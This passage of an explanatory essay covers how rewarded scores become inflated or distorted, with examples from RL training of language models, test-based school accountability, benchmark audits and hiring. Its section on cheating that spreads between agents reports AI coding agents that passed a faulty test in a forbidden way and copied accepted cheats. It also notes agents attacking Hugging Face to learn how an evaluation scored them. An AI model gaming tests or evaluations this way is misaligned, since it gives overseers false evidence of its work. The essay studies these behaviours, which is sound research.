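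The increased use of code can explain only part of the gain. If each type of answer had remained as accurate as before, raising the share with code from 65% to 90% would have increased the overall score by about 8 points, and using code every time by 11.5. Random rewards increased it by 21.4 points, so at least one type of answer must also have become more accurate.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, present strong evidence for their argument that the model was recalling test problems from its training data. When they gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. It also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. On a benchmark released after the model, it completed none.

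They then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. Correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model's performance, random rewards did not reliably improve it, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined it. Shao and colleagues' own results were similar. On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards clearly did better than the other rewards, which changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

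Random rewards can still strengthen what a model has memorised because GRPO uses clipping, which limits how much one update can change a word's probability. With a limit of 20%, a word that starts at 0.85 has a lower limit of 0.68 and an upper limit of 1.02. Training counteracts random changes that take the probability below the lower limit, but the probability can never reach the upper limit because it cannot exceed 1. On average, the word therefore becomes more likely. A word that starts at 0.5 has no such bias because its probability can cross either limit. A model is usually most confident about words it has memorised, so the bias strengthens these the most.

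In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues also attribute the gains to clipping, and add that large gains from random rewards need not reflect "genuine capability improvements". *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead argues that clipping with random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. The researchers believe that their training problems were not contaminated. Even if they are right, the model could still have memorised test problems, as Wu and colleagues found.

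*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looked inside the model for parts that switch it from reasoning to recall. It counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This weakens the evidence, because a model can also start getting a question right by chance or by learning the required format.

Contamination and clipping can both contribute, since contamination supplies the memorised answers and clipping strengthens them. With correct rewards and new problems, Wu and colleagues' Qwen model came to exceed the best of 16 attempts by the original model, so the evidence does not show that gains from reward training are illusory in general. But a researcher who tested a new reward only on Qwen and MATH-500 could easily have mistaken recall for better reasoning.

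### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model's response to a score can also depend on what other agents do, even when its weights do not change. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit a correct program that failed it, while a cheating agent wrote a program that passed it in a way the instructions forbade. Most of the 17 experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

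When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, but in teams 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When he gave single agents that sentence, 44% cheated, while only 6% of team agents cheated without it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) likewise found that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in July 2026 seemed aimed mainly at learning how an evaluation scored them, rather than stealing its answers.

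Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats still cheated.

Vaid suggests that the label may work as permission, or that the teammate's code may show agents how to pass a test they could not pass honestly. Both seem to contribute, because permission explains why the label matters, and the example explains why so many agents copied cheats marked as rejected in the record.

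Cheating also carried over to a second problem, which agents worked on without seeing any teammates' work. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. This suggests that the effect depended on what was in the conversation, unlike a habit that training has built into the weights.

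Vaid also placed a single cheat in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread evidently depends heavily on the task.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, but much less once the cheat had been rewarded. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, compared with 82% if it marked the cheat as accepted.

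Models also differed. In all 84 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. This may not hold for other Claude models or other tasks, since Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary work, because honest agents had no way to pass and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Still, testing models one at a time can miss this behavior. A developer who tested GPT-5.6 Luna on its own would have seen it cheat in 7% of cases, and could not have predicted from that rate that nearly every copy would cheat after seeing one cheat accepted.

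## Neglect of abilities that the score leaves out

Rewarding a score can do harm even when the score is accurate and nobody cheats. If a school rewards teachers for arithmetic results, pupils may really get better at arithmetic but worse at writing, because their teachers spend less time on writing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, treats this kind of neglect as a distinct form of reward hacking that needs no malicious agent. The survey recommends against counting such neglect together with exploits such as tampering with a test.

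### The multitask model

The standard analysis comes from an economics paper, Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In the paper's model, a reward can have both effects, because it changes how hard people work and how they divide their effort among tasks.

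Suppose a teacher divides her effort between basic skills and higher-order thinking. The school can measure only the first and pays her α for each unit of it. She adds effort to each task until another unit costs her as much as it earns, which is α for basic skills and nothing for thinking. If her personal cost depends only on total hours, another hour costs her the same on either task, so any positive α leads her to put all her effort into basic skills. She will divide her time as the school wishes only if α is zero.

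Suppose a student has ten hours to divide between two abilities. If she spends *a* hours on one and *b* on the other, the true value is √*a* + √*b*, so the first few hours on each ability help the most. Five hours on each gives a value of 4.47. If only the first ability is rewarded, she spends all ten hours on it and the value falls by 29%, to 3.16.

Partial neglect lowers the value much less. If the student acts as though the first ability were worth twice as much as the second, she spends eight hours on the first and two on the second. The value is then 4.24, which is 5% below the best possible.

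The reward may also make her work longer. If she would have studied for only four hours without it, two on each ability, the value would have been 2.83, so the lopsided ten hours are still an improvement. Opponents of test-based pay therefore need to show that the neglected abilities matter enough to outweigh the extra effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume this in their best-known result, which is that a fixed wage is better than any reward for the measured task if the job is worthless without the unmeasured one. In the student's case, this assumption would replace √*a* + √*b* with √*a* × √*b*, which makes ten hours on one ability worth nothing.

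The result also depends on whether the tasks compete. When the teacher is indifferent to risk and puts some effort into both tasks, the best reward is

α = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂,

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task, *C*₁₂ is how much effort on one raises the cost of further effort on the other, and *C*₂₂ is how fast the second task gets harder as she does more of it. If both benefits are 1 and the ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is 0.5, the best reward is 0.5. If teaching basic skills instead makes it easier to teach thinking, so that the ratio is −0.5, the best reward is 1.5. A school that rewards reading scores could be right to do so if fluent readers are also easier to teach to argue.

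A field experiment in Chinese factories gives the model some support. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) offered workers a bonus for quantity and secretly hired inspectors to check quality. Workers sacrificed quality for quantity, but the effect was statistically significant only among those whose basic pay was a flat rate. Workers on piece rates already had a reason to favour quantity, which may be why the bonus affected them less. The sample was fairly small (126 workers, according to an earlier version of the paper), and factory work is quite different from reasoning.

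### A theorem about AI systems

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI. They start from five assumptions.

- **Several qualities.** Good work has more than one dimension, such as accuracy, clarity and caution.
- **Finite evaluation.** The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than the work has.
- **Effective optimisation.** The system's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
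- **Limited resources.** The system has a fixed amount of effort, such as computation, to divide among the dimensions.
- **Interacting tools.** Each tool an agent can use adds a dimension of quality, and so do many pairs of tools, because the agent has to combine them properly.

For the proof, Wang and Huang also assume that the system divides its effort as if each dimension had a certain weight. For a dimension that the evaluation covers, the weight is λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*, where *w* is the dimension's true importance, *r* is its weight in the reward and λ is how strongly the reward drives behaviour. For any other dimension, the weight is only (1 − λ)*w*.

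They conclude from the first four assumptions and this rule that the system will put too little effort into whatever the evaluation omits, whichever training method the developer uses. They call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". The weights also imply that a system can neglect an ability that developers measure, if the reward for that ability is smaller than its importance. If the reward overvalues pleasing the user, the system will flatter.

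The theorem establishes that some neglect occurs, but not that it is serious. In the student's example, where *r* and *w* are both 1, a λ of 0.5 gives the split of eight hours and two, which reduces the value by 5%. With a λ of 0.1, the reduction is about 0.1%.

The second assumption may not hold, because a single score can reflect many qualities. Wang and Huang argue that an evaluator that gives one overall score covers only one dimension, however sophisticated it is. But if the student's reward were the single number √*a* + √*b*, she would still spend five hours on each ability. To prevent neglect, the score must respond to everything valuable in the right proportions. No real judge does this perfectly, as the AI judges that reward style show, so some neglect is likely in practice. The amount depends on the judge's errors, and counting how many scores it gives does not measure those errors.

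The fifth assumption supports a more alarming claim, that neglect grows without limit as agents get more tools. If every pair of tools interacts, 10 tools create 55 dimensions and 100 tools create 5,050. A developer who checks two dimensions per tool covers 36% of them in the first case and 4% in the second. Wang and Huang infer that the distortion must get worse as coverage falls, but their first theorem does not show this. With the square-root values used above, equally important dimensions and a λ of 0.5, the loss falls from 5.7% of the achievable value with 10 tools to 1.7% with 100, because an evaluation that covers almost nothing draws little effort away from everything else. The claim could still hold if developers put much larger rewards on the few things they check. Wang and Huang concede that the number of dimensions also depends on how the analyst divides up quality.

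Wang and Huang leave empirical tests to future work. They suggest giving the same model more tools and checking whether it gets worse at things the evaluation omits.

### What happens to a model's other abilities

Practice in one area can help in others, so training does not always fit the fourth assumption, that effort has a fixed total and more for one ability means less for another. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics problems in different ways. They then tested the resulting models on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation.

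| Training on mathematics | Mathematics average (%) | Non-reasoning average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 45.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| Imitating a larger model's long reasoning | 49.8 | 21.1 |
| Imitating a larger model's shorter solutions | 32.3 | 29.0 |

Only the models that learned by imitation lost other abilities. The model rewarded only for mathematics improved on the other tasks as well. Some of this improvement may reflect better answering habits, since the original model had not been trained as an assistant and scored just 10% on the conversation questions.

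However, reinforcement learning sometimes weakens other abilities. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images as well as text, only on reasoning rewards. Its performance on a perception task fell by 7%. When they mixed general tasks into the training and gave more weight to those on which progress was slow or unstable, performance rose by 2%. They also found that several publicly available reasoning models were worse at perception than the models they were built from. One exception was MiMo-VL-7B-RL, whose developers had used a wider mix of rewards.

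Wang and Huang's theorem compares a system with the best possible division of effort, not with its earlier self, so an improvement in unrewarded abilities does not refute it. Huan and colleagues' model might have improved even more at following instructions if the reward had covered that ability. But gains in mathematics often do not weaken other abilities, and a developer has to test those abilities to find out whether a particular gain did.

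### People who think an algorithm is judging them

Job applicants also emphasise what they believe the assessor rewards. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. People who thought an AI would assess them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human assessor. The table gives the difference in analytical self-presentation in some of these studies. The figures for the two ranking tasks are approximate conversions from correlations.

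| Setting | Participants | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers applying for an event-planning job | 278 | 0.25 |
| Imagined college application | 513 | 0.44 |
| Imagined job application, representative US sample | 1,166 | 0.30 |
| Ranking one's own attributes to join a real research pool | 1,789 | 0.22 |
| The same ranking task, with a third group assessed by both | 2,330 | 0.30 |

The freelancers' job was real, but unlike in the other studies in the table, the researchers could not guarantee random assignment. In the ranking tasks, participants ordered four analytical and four intuitive attributes by how well each described them. The effect was smaller but did not disappear when participants expected an AI to make the first assessment and a human to make the final decision.

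Much of the change seems to come from participants' belief, mistaken or at least untested, that an AI would value analytical traits more than a human would. In one experiment, some participants first had to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong, and they then ranked themselves much as people with a human assessor did. Many more people dropped out of this group than the others, which makes the comparison less reliable.

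These studies show that participants described themselves differently, but not that their reasoning or creativity changed. Goergen and colleagues call the ranking task behavioural because participants had to choose which traits to put first, but this is still self-description. The evidence is stronger for intuition than for other traits. *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (2026), an article for managers by the same researchers, describes applicants as muting empathy and creativity. In the research paper, the lower creativity comes from exploratory questions in one study, which also found less emphasis on ethical and social considerations.

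How people describe themselves can still affect whether they get a job. If an employer had required an average of at least 6 out of 7 on the analytical questions, 27% of the participants in one study would have passed only when an AI assessed them. That figure probably overstates the effect, because some people would pass on one occasion and fail on another even with the same assessor.

People's work can also change when they expect an AI to judge it. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 people to write captions for 20 images, with a $1 bonus for each caption in the top 30%. They told some that ChatGPT would judge how interesting, effortful and accurate the captions were, and others that a graduate would judge them on the same criteria. The captions written for ChatGPT were 0.28 SD longer but took less time. Those writers also pasted in text for 20.1%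 of their captions, compared with 10.4% in the other group.

It is less clear whether quality fell. Among captions of equal length, those written for ChatGPT scored 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations lower. Without the adjustment for length, ChatGPT still scored them lower, but human graders scored them slightly higher, at 5.07 out of 9 compared with 4.97. Longer captions contain more detail, so the adjustment removes part of what made them good. The experiment is convincing evidence that people work differently for an AI judge, but weaker evidence that they neglect quality.

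### How an average can hide neglect

Assessors who measure several abilities can still lose sight of a weak one when they combine the results. Suppose a system scores 100, 100 and 10 on three abilities. The arithmetic mean is 70, which looks respectable. The geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, is about 46. The harmonic mean, 3 divided by the sum of 1/100, 1/100 and 1/10, is 25.

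The choice of mean also affects how much a developer gains by improving an ability. With the arithmetic mean, a ten-point improvement counts the same in any ability. Raising the weakest score from 10 to 20 adds 3 points to the arithmetic mean, 12 to the geometric mean and 18 to the harmonic mean, so the last two give a developer much more reason to work on the weakness.

All three belong to one family, the generalised means:

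*M*ₚ = [(*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ)/*n*]^(1/*p*).

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores, and *p* determines how much strengths can make up for weaknesses. The arithmetic mean corresponds to *p* = 1 and the harmonic mean to *p* = −1, while the geometric mean is the limit as *p* approaches 0. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the mean approaches the lowest score.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applied this family to Hendrycks and colleagues' battery of ten abilities. Fourati argues that a generally intelligent system needs adequate competence in everything essential, and proposes averaging *M*ₚ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

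| Model | Arithmetic mean (%) | Geometric mean (%) | Harmonic mean (%) | Fourati's measure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

The lower figures for GPT-5 come mostly from its score of zero for storing new memories. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with one millionth. This choice largely determines the result. If he had used 1% instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39%. The measure correctly shows that GPT-5 has a severe weakness, but the 24% is not a meaningful estimate of its overall progress.

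A hard test can also lower a strict average even when the model isn't weak in the ability being tested. Fourati tried his method on 17 benchmarks, on which GPT-5.1 has an arithmetic mean of 58% and a harmonic mean of about 11%. Much of the difference comes from a score of 1% on MathArena Apex, a set of very difficult competition problems. Leaving out that benchmark raises the harmonic mean to 28%. Yet GPT-5.1 scored 94% on another mathematics competition, so the 1% is hardly a sign that mathematics was neglected. A low score reveals neglect only if the tests are comparable in difficulty, for example because each is scored relative to the same group of people.

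Each ability score may be an average that hides a low score on one of its parts. GPT-5 got 70% for reasoning on new problems, despite scoring zero on the part that tests whether it can adapt when the rules change. Fourati's weighted geometric mean of the same parts is 19%. Publishing each part's score would show the gap without requiring agreement on a formula for combining them.

No formula can reveal a weakness that nobody tested. If the assessors in the first example had left out the third ability, the remaining scores would be 100 and 100, and all of these means would be 100.

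## How to tell a real gain from an inflated score

The same rise in a rewarded score can come from people reasoning better or from their only having learned the test. To tell which, an assessor has to compare the score with something the reward has not affected. This could be another test, the pattern of answers within the same test, later performance, or a second attempt by the same person. Each comparison detects some kinds of inflation and misses others.

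Older validity studies cannot replace these comparisons. In *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, Ho and Polikoff (2025) argue that evidence gathered when a test had no stakes cannot justify using it to hold schools accountable. Test developers often check what a score means for an individual pupil, but leave governments to check whether scores are also a sound basis for rewards and penalties.

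### Audit tests

An audit test measures the same ability as the rewarded test, but people have little incentive to raise its scores. If pupils improve by 0.4 SD on the rewarded test and by 0.1 SD on the audit test, only about a quarter of the gain has carried over.

Most of the evidence comes from American schools. States hold schools accountable for results on state tests, while a sample of pupils in every state also takes the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which has few consequences. Daniel Koretz, who has studied school testing for decades, told Education Week (2008) that a test is like a political poll, because both use a small sample to draw conclusions about something much larger. A poll would stop working if campaigners could find the people in the sample and win over only them.

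Suppose a curriculum has 100 topics and the test covers 20 of them. Pupils know half of the tested topics and half of the rest, so they score 50%. Teachers then concentrate on the tested topics. Pupils now know 16 of those 20, but only 30 of the other 80. Their score has risen to 80%, while the share of the curriculum they know has fallen from 50% to 46%. Koretz stressed that this can happen even when every question is a good one. Researchers have found some of the most serious inflation in Kentucky, whose test followed the state's own teaching standards.

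In Texas, a state test determined whether pupils could graduate and affected how schools assessed teachers. The state published the questions after each round, and the next year's were very similar. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) found in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* that between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 SD, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP, the national test, they rose by 0.13 SD for white pupils and 0.15 SD for the others, between a quarter and a half of the gain on the state test. Black and Hispanic pupils also appeared to be catching up with white pupils in reading on the state test, but not on NAEP.

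Klein and colleagues compared average scores instead of pass rates, because the same improvement can change a pass rate by very different amounts. A gain of 0.3 standard deviations raises a 50% pass rate to 62%, but a 90% pass rate only to 94%.

An audit test has to cover the right ability, and the comparison is most open to dispute on this point. If Texas schools taught material that NAEP left out, some of the gain that didn't appear on NAEP was real. Effort matters less, because even if pupils try less hard on NAEP, their gains are unaffected as long as they do so every year.

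The newest comparison, *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), covers the whole country. It reports an average gap of 0.05 SD between state tests and NAEP for every two years. The table gives the average changes in reading and mathematics for grades 4 and 8. Both the average and the table leave out 2019–2022, a three-year period that included the pandemic, when scores fell 0.16 SD on state tests and 0.14 SD on NAEP.

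| Period | Change on state tests (SD) | Change on NAEP (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2011 | +0.094 | +0.026 |
| 2011–2013 | +0.043 | +0.033 |
| 2013–2015 | +0.053 | −0.033 |
| 2015–2017 | +0.023 | −0.013 |
| 2017–2019 | +0.019 | −0.035 |
| 2022–2024 | +0.044 | −0.006 |

In each two-year period since 2013, scores rose slightly on state tests and fell slightly on NAEP. The gap between these changes for 2013–2015 is based on only 26 comparisons, because most states were changing their tests. The gap is smaller than in Texas in the 1990s, where it was roughly 0.08 to 0.18 SD every two years. It could reflect inflation or a closer match between state tests and what schools teach, and the researchers do not try to separate the two. They estimate that true changes on the two kinds of test correlate at 0.74 to 0.83, so the tests probably measure somewhat different skills.

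An audit test can also be too imprecise to detect inflation. NAEP typically tests about 1,750 pupils in each state, grade and subject, and its measure of a state's two-year change has a typical error of about 0.05 SD, which is as large as the average gap. It can therefore reveal inflation across the country, but not in one state over two years. Longer periods help, because a gap growing at that rate would reach 0.25 SD after ten years while the sampling error stayed about the same. But about a third of state tests change in each two-year period, so if those changes were independent, only 13% of tests would last ten years without one.

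Even a clear gap does not show what caused it. *Source of Lake Wobegon* blames cheating by school staff for inflated scores and calls the evidence that high stakes inflate them "less than abundant". It also criticizes one of the main studies for naming neither the school district nor the tests. The cause matters for choosing a remedy, since better security would stop leaks but not keep teachers from neglecting untested topics. It matters less for detection, because the score is inflated either way.

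### Reworded and new questions for AI models

Developers can audit a benchmark by rewording its questions. If a model can solve an arithmetic problem about Anna's apples, it should also solve the same problem about Omar's oranges. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites several studies in which paraphrases or changed names drastically altered scores. A drop can mean that the model had memorised the original wording, or that it has a real skill that depends on familiar phrasing. In both cases, the original score overstated how well the model would do for a user who words problems differently.

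Questions written after a model's training data ends are a stronger check because the model cannot have seen them in any wording. They must be newer than the data used in every stage of training, including fine-tuning, and the model must not have web access during the test.

New questions may also be harder than the old ones. An older model can help check this if its training ended before the original benchmark came out. Suppose a new model scores 90% on the old questions and 78% on the new ones, while the older model scores 60% on both. The new questions are probably no harder, and about 12 points of the new model's score on the old questions look inflated. If the older model instead scores 50% on the new questions, most of the new model's drop is probably due to difficulty.

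Testing a model on new questions of the same type can fail to reveal that its score rose through practice with the format. After extra training on murder mysteries, for example, Olmo 3 also did better on murder mysteries that hadn't been copied into its training data, but not on detective puzzles. A test on new murder mysteries would have shown a real gain, but only in solving murder mysteries. To claim better reasoning, a developer has to test the model on less similar problems.

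### Patterns within a test

Assessors without a second test can look for signs of inflation in the answers they already have. Measurement invariance is the broadest of these checks. We can write the expected score on part *j* of a test as

expected score = τⱼ + λⱼ × ability,

where τⱼ is the score of someone with average ability and λⱼ (the loading) is how strongly that part depends on the ability. Invariance requires both numbers to stay the same between groups or occasions. Researchers usually let them differ at first, then force the loadings to be equal, and then the τ values too. If the model fits the data clearly worse after one of these steps, the test no longer works in the same way.

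Suppose three parts of a test have loadings of 1, 0.8 and 0.5 on a shared ability. If that ability grows by 0.2 SD, the three scores should rise by 0.20, 0.16 and 0.10. If they actually rise by 0.60, 0.16 and 0.10, something other than the shared ability has added 0.40 to the first part, perhaps applicants' practice on matrix puzzles.

The check cannot detect inflation that follows the same proportions as ability, so failing it is more informative than passing it. A trick that raised the three scores by 0.50, 0.40 and 0.25 would look like an ability gain of 0.5 SD. Such inflation is especially likely when every part of the test uses the same kind of question. It may be why many studies find invariance after practice even though the gains don't carry over to other tests.

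Researchers who suspect a particular distortion can measure it and add it to the model they use to estimate ability. Jendryczko and colleagues did this with anxiety. In their model, anxiety can directly lower a person's chance of solving a question, so two equally able people can get different scores. After they accounted for this effect, anxious people were no less able than others in any of the seven sessions.

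**Item drift** is a change in how hard one question is compared with the rest. An assessor can find it by taking people from two different years who have the same total score and comparing the share who solved each question. If 50% solved question 7 last year and 80% solved it this year, while results on the other questions hardly changed, question 7 may have leaked.

If many questions have leaked, however, the total score is inflated too, so comparing people with equal totals hides part of the inflation. Researchers can instead match people on a few questions known to be secure. Koretz and McCaffrey (2005), in *Using IRT DIF Methods to Evaluate the Validity of Score Gains*, compared matching by scores with matching by items. They looked for drift in NAEP's eighth-grade mathematics questions between 1990 and 2000 in five states with large gains and five with small ones. Drift alone does not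 prove inflation, since questions about fractions also become easier when schools teach fractions better. Scores can also be inflated without drift if every question becomes easier by the same amount.

Response times can reveal that someone knew an answer in advance. The assessor estimates how long each question usually takes and how fast each person usually works. If a question normally takes 60 seconds and an applicant tends to be 20% quicker than average, she should need about 48 seconds. A correct answer after six seconds is suspicious, particularly if she is fast only on questions that have circulated online. Honest practice also makes applicants faster, but on most of the test. Someone who copies from a chatbot may take about as long on easy questions as on hard ones. Cheats can defeat this check by waiting before they answer.

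**Person fit** is how well someone's pattern of right and wrong answers matches their overall score. People usually solve easy questions more often than hard ones. In a common model, the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(difficulty − ability)), so someone with an ability of 0 has an 88% chance of solving a question with a difficulty of −2 and a 12% chance of solving one with a difficulty of 2. They are about 55 times as likely to solve only the easy question as to solve only the hard one. An applicant who misses several easy questions but solves hard ones may have had the answers to some of the hard ones beforehand.

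There are also innocent explanations, such as a careless start or trouble with the language of certain questions. An applicant who leaves the whole test to a strong model will fit the pattern, because the answers look like those of a very able person. False alarms also add up, so an assessor who runs ten independent checks, each of which wrongly flags 1% of honest people, will flag almost 10% of them at least once.

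### Estimating the abilities behind AI benchmarks

Language models take dozens of benchmarks, so researchers can also look for structure across them. Kearns's method treats each benchmark score as the combined result of a few hidden abilities, plus an error specific to that benchmark:

score = (loading₁ × ability₁) + (loading₂ × ability₂) + … + error.

Each ability in turn depends partly on the logarithm of the model's size. Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so an ordinary factor analysis may find a "general ability" that mostly reflects size. Kearns also converts the scores to a scale on which a gain near 0% or 100% counts for more, because scores level off at both ends.

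Kearns applied the method to 19 sets of reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. With the new method, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%, which looks more like a set of distinct abilities. Including model size does not seem to have caused the change, because the shares were almost the same (41%, 37% and 14%) when Kearns converted the scores but left size out.

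A good estimate of ability should predict performance on tasks that weren't used to make the estimate. Kearns left out each set of tasks in turn, estimated the abilities from the other 18, and used them to predict the best models' scores on the set left out. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method and 3.56 for predictions from model size alone. The improvement over the earlier method is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from a single set of tasks.

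The method could still help detect inflated scores. If a model does much better on one benchmark than its estimated abilities predict, the benchmark's questions may have been in its training data. But the model may just be unusually good at that kind of task, so the result is a reason to investigate, not proof of inflation. If a developer has prepared a model for all the benchmarks at once, the method will count the shared inflation as ability. Checks for measurement invariance in tests for people have the same problem.

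### Later performance

To check whether a test still predicts good work, an employer needs test scores and a measure of performance that the scores have not influenced. If supervisors know who did well on the test, they may rate those people more highly, and the test will seem to work even if it doesn't.

In *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) consider traditional validation inadequate for judging gains on a rewarded test, partly because inflating everyone's score equally leaves the scores' correlations with other measures unchanged. Tracking outcomes is therefore better at showing whether a test still ranks people well than whether an average gain is real.

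It also requires a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of noticing that a test's validity has dropped from 0.31 to 0.22, an employer would need about 1,700 people from before the change and 1,700 from after it. Few employers hire that many people for similar jobs.

An employer can usually measure the performance only of people it hired, and this can make a sound test seem to have become less predictive. Suppose a firm used to hire the top half of applicants by test score and now hires the top tenth. If the correlation between score and performance stays at 0.31 among all applicants, it falls from 0.19 to 0.13 among new staff because their scores vary less, an effect called range restriction. The firm can avoid this problem by comparing how much performance rises with each extra test point before and after the change, as long as it selects only by test score.

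Most firms also interview people, which creates a worse problem. Suppose test scores and interview ratings are unrelated among applicants, and correlate with job performance at 0.31 and 0.42 respectively. The firm standardizes and adds the two scores, then hires the top tenth. Among those hired, test scores correlate with performance at only about 0.01, so a manager who looked only at the staff would conclude that the test was worthless. The correlation nearly disappears because people with modest test scores got in by doing very well in the interview, and their other strengths make up for their lower scores.

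The firm can recover the true relationship by including both the scores and the interview ratings in its analysis, but only if it kept the ratings and they cover everything that influenced its decisions. Otherwise it would have to hire some people regardless of their scores. AI developers have an advantage because they can also run rejected versions on real tasks, whereas an employer rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed.

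### Checking individual applicants

These comparisons can show that scores are inflated on average, but not which applicants' scores are inflated. To check one applicant, an employer can repeat the test under supervision with different questions. But most honest high scorers will do worse the second time, because they were probably a little lucky the first time.

Suppose an applicant scores 2 SD above average at home on a test with a reliability of 0.8. If she was honest, her expected score under supervision is 1.6, with a standard deviation of 0.6, ignoring any gain from practice. She has only a one-in-four chance of matching her first score, so requiring her to match it would be very unfair. A fairer rule would flag anyone with her first score who gets less than 0.6 on the retest. This flags about 5% of honest applicants with that score and catches about 73% of cheats whose real ability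 is typical of applicants. More able cheats will often get through, though hiring them also does less harm.

AI-text detectors are cheaper, but they work only on written answers, so they can't check a multiple-choice test. Harwood, Roulin and Iqbal (2024), in *Anything you can do, I can do*, tested one detector, GPTZero, on situational judgement tests, which ask how someone would handle a described situation. One of their studies compared 107,805 applicants to professional programmes before and after ChatGPT's release, and the other was an experiment with 138 people. In both, GPTZero was poor at recognising ChatGPT's text and wrongly flagged many human answers. Detectors and language models have changed since then, so an employer would need recent error rates for its own kind of question.

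Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false accusations when few people cheat. Suppose 30 of 1,000 applicants cheat, and a detector catches 80% of cheats and flags 5% of honest people. It flags 24 of the 30 cheats and about 48 of the 970 honest applicants, so only a third of its flags are correct. The table shows how that share changes with other figures, keeping the 80% catch rate fixed.

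| Share of people who cheated | Share of honest people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | 33% |
| 3% | 1% | 71% |
| 15% | 5% | 74% |
| 30% | 5% | 87% |

An employer can therefore get much more reliable flags by checking only its shortlist. If 3% of applicants copy a strong model's answers, they can make up 30% of the top tenth, as calculated earlier, and most flags in that group are right. A second check on those who fail the first also helps. If it has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, 19 cheats and 2 or 3 honest people out of the original 1,000 will fail both. A second AI-text detector would probably not be independent, because an honest applicant whose style resembles a chatbot's may fail both detectors. A supervised retest comes closer to being independent.

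The number of flags is also a poor guide to how common cheating is. In the example, the detector flags 7.25% of applicants. An employer who assumes it wrongly flags 5% of honest applicants will correctly estimate that 3% cheated. If the employer instead assumes 7%, the estimate drops to 0.3%.

Surveys of recruiters cannot fill this gap. *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* (Kitson, 2026) reported that 89% of employers in the UK and Ireland believed they had turned away real candidates whose applications seemed fake or AI-generated. The figure comes from a survey of 500 respondents there by Greenhouse, a recruitment software company. According to *Is That Applicant Real?* (Employment Practices Solutions, 2026), Greenhouse surveyed 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers across five countries. The headline of *'No recruiting team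 can talk to thousands of people'* (Cawley, 2026) says recruiters "admit" to turning away real candidates, which makes a belief sound like an established fact.

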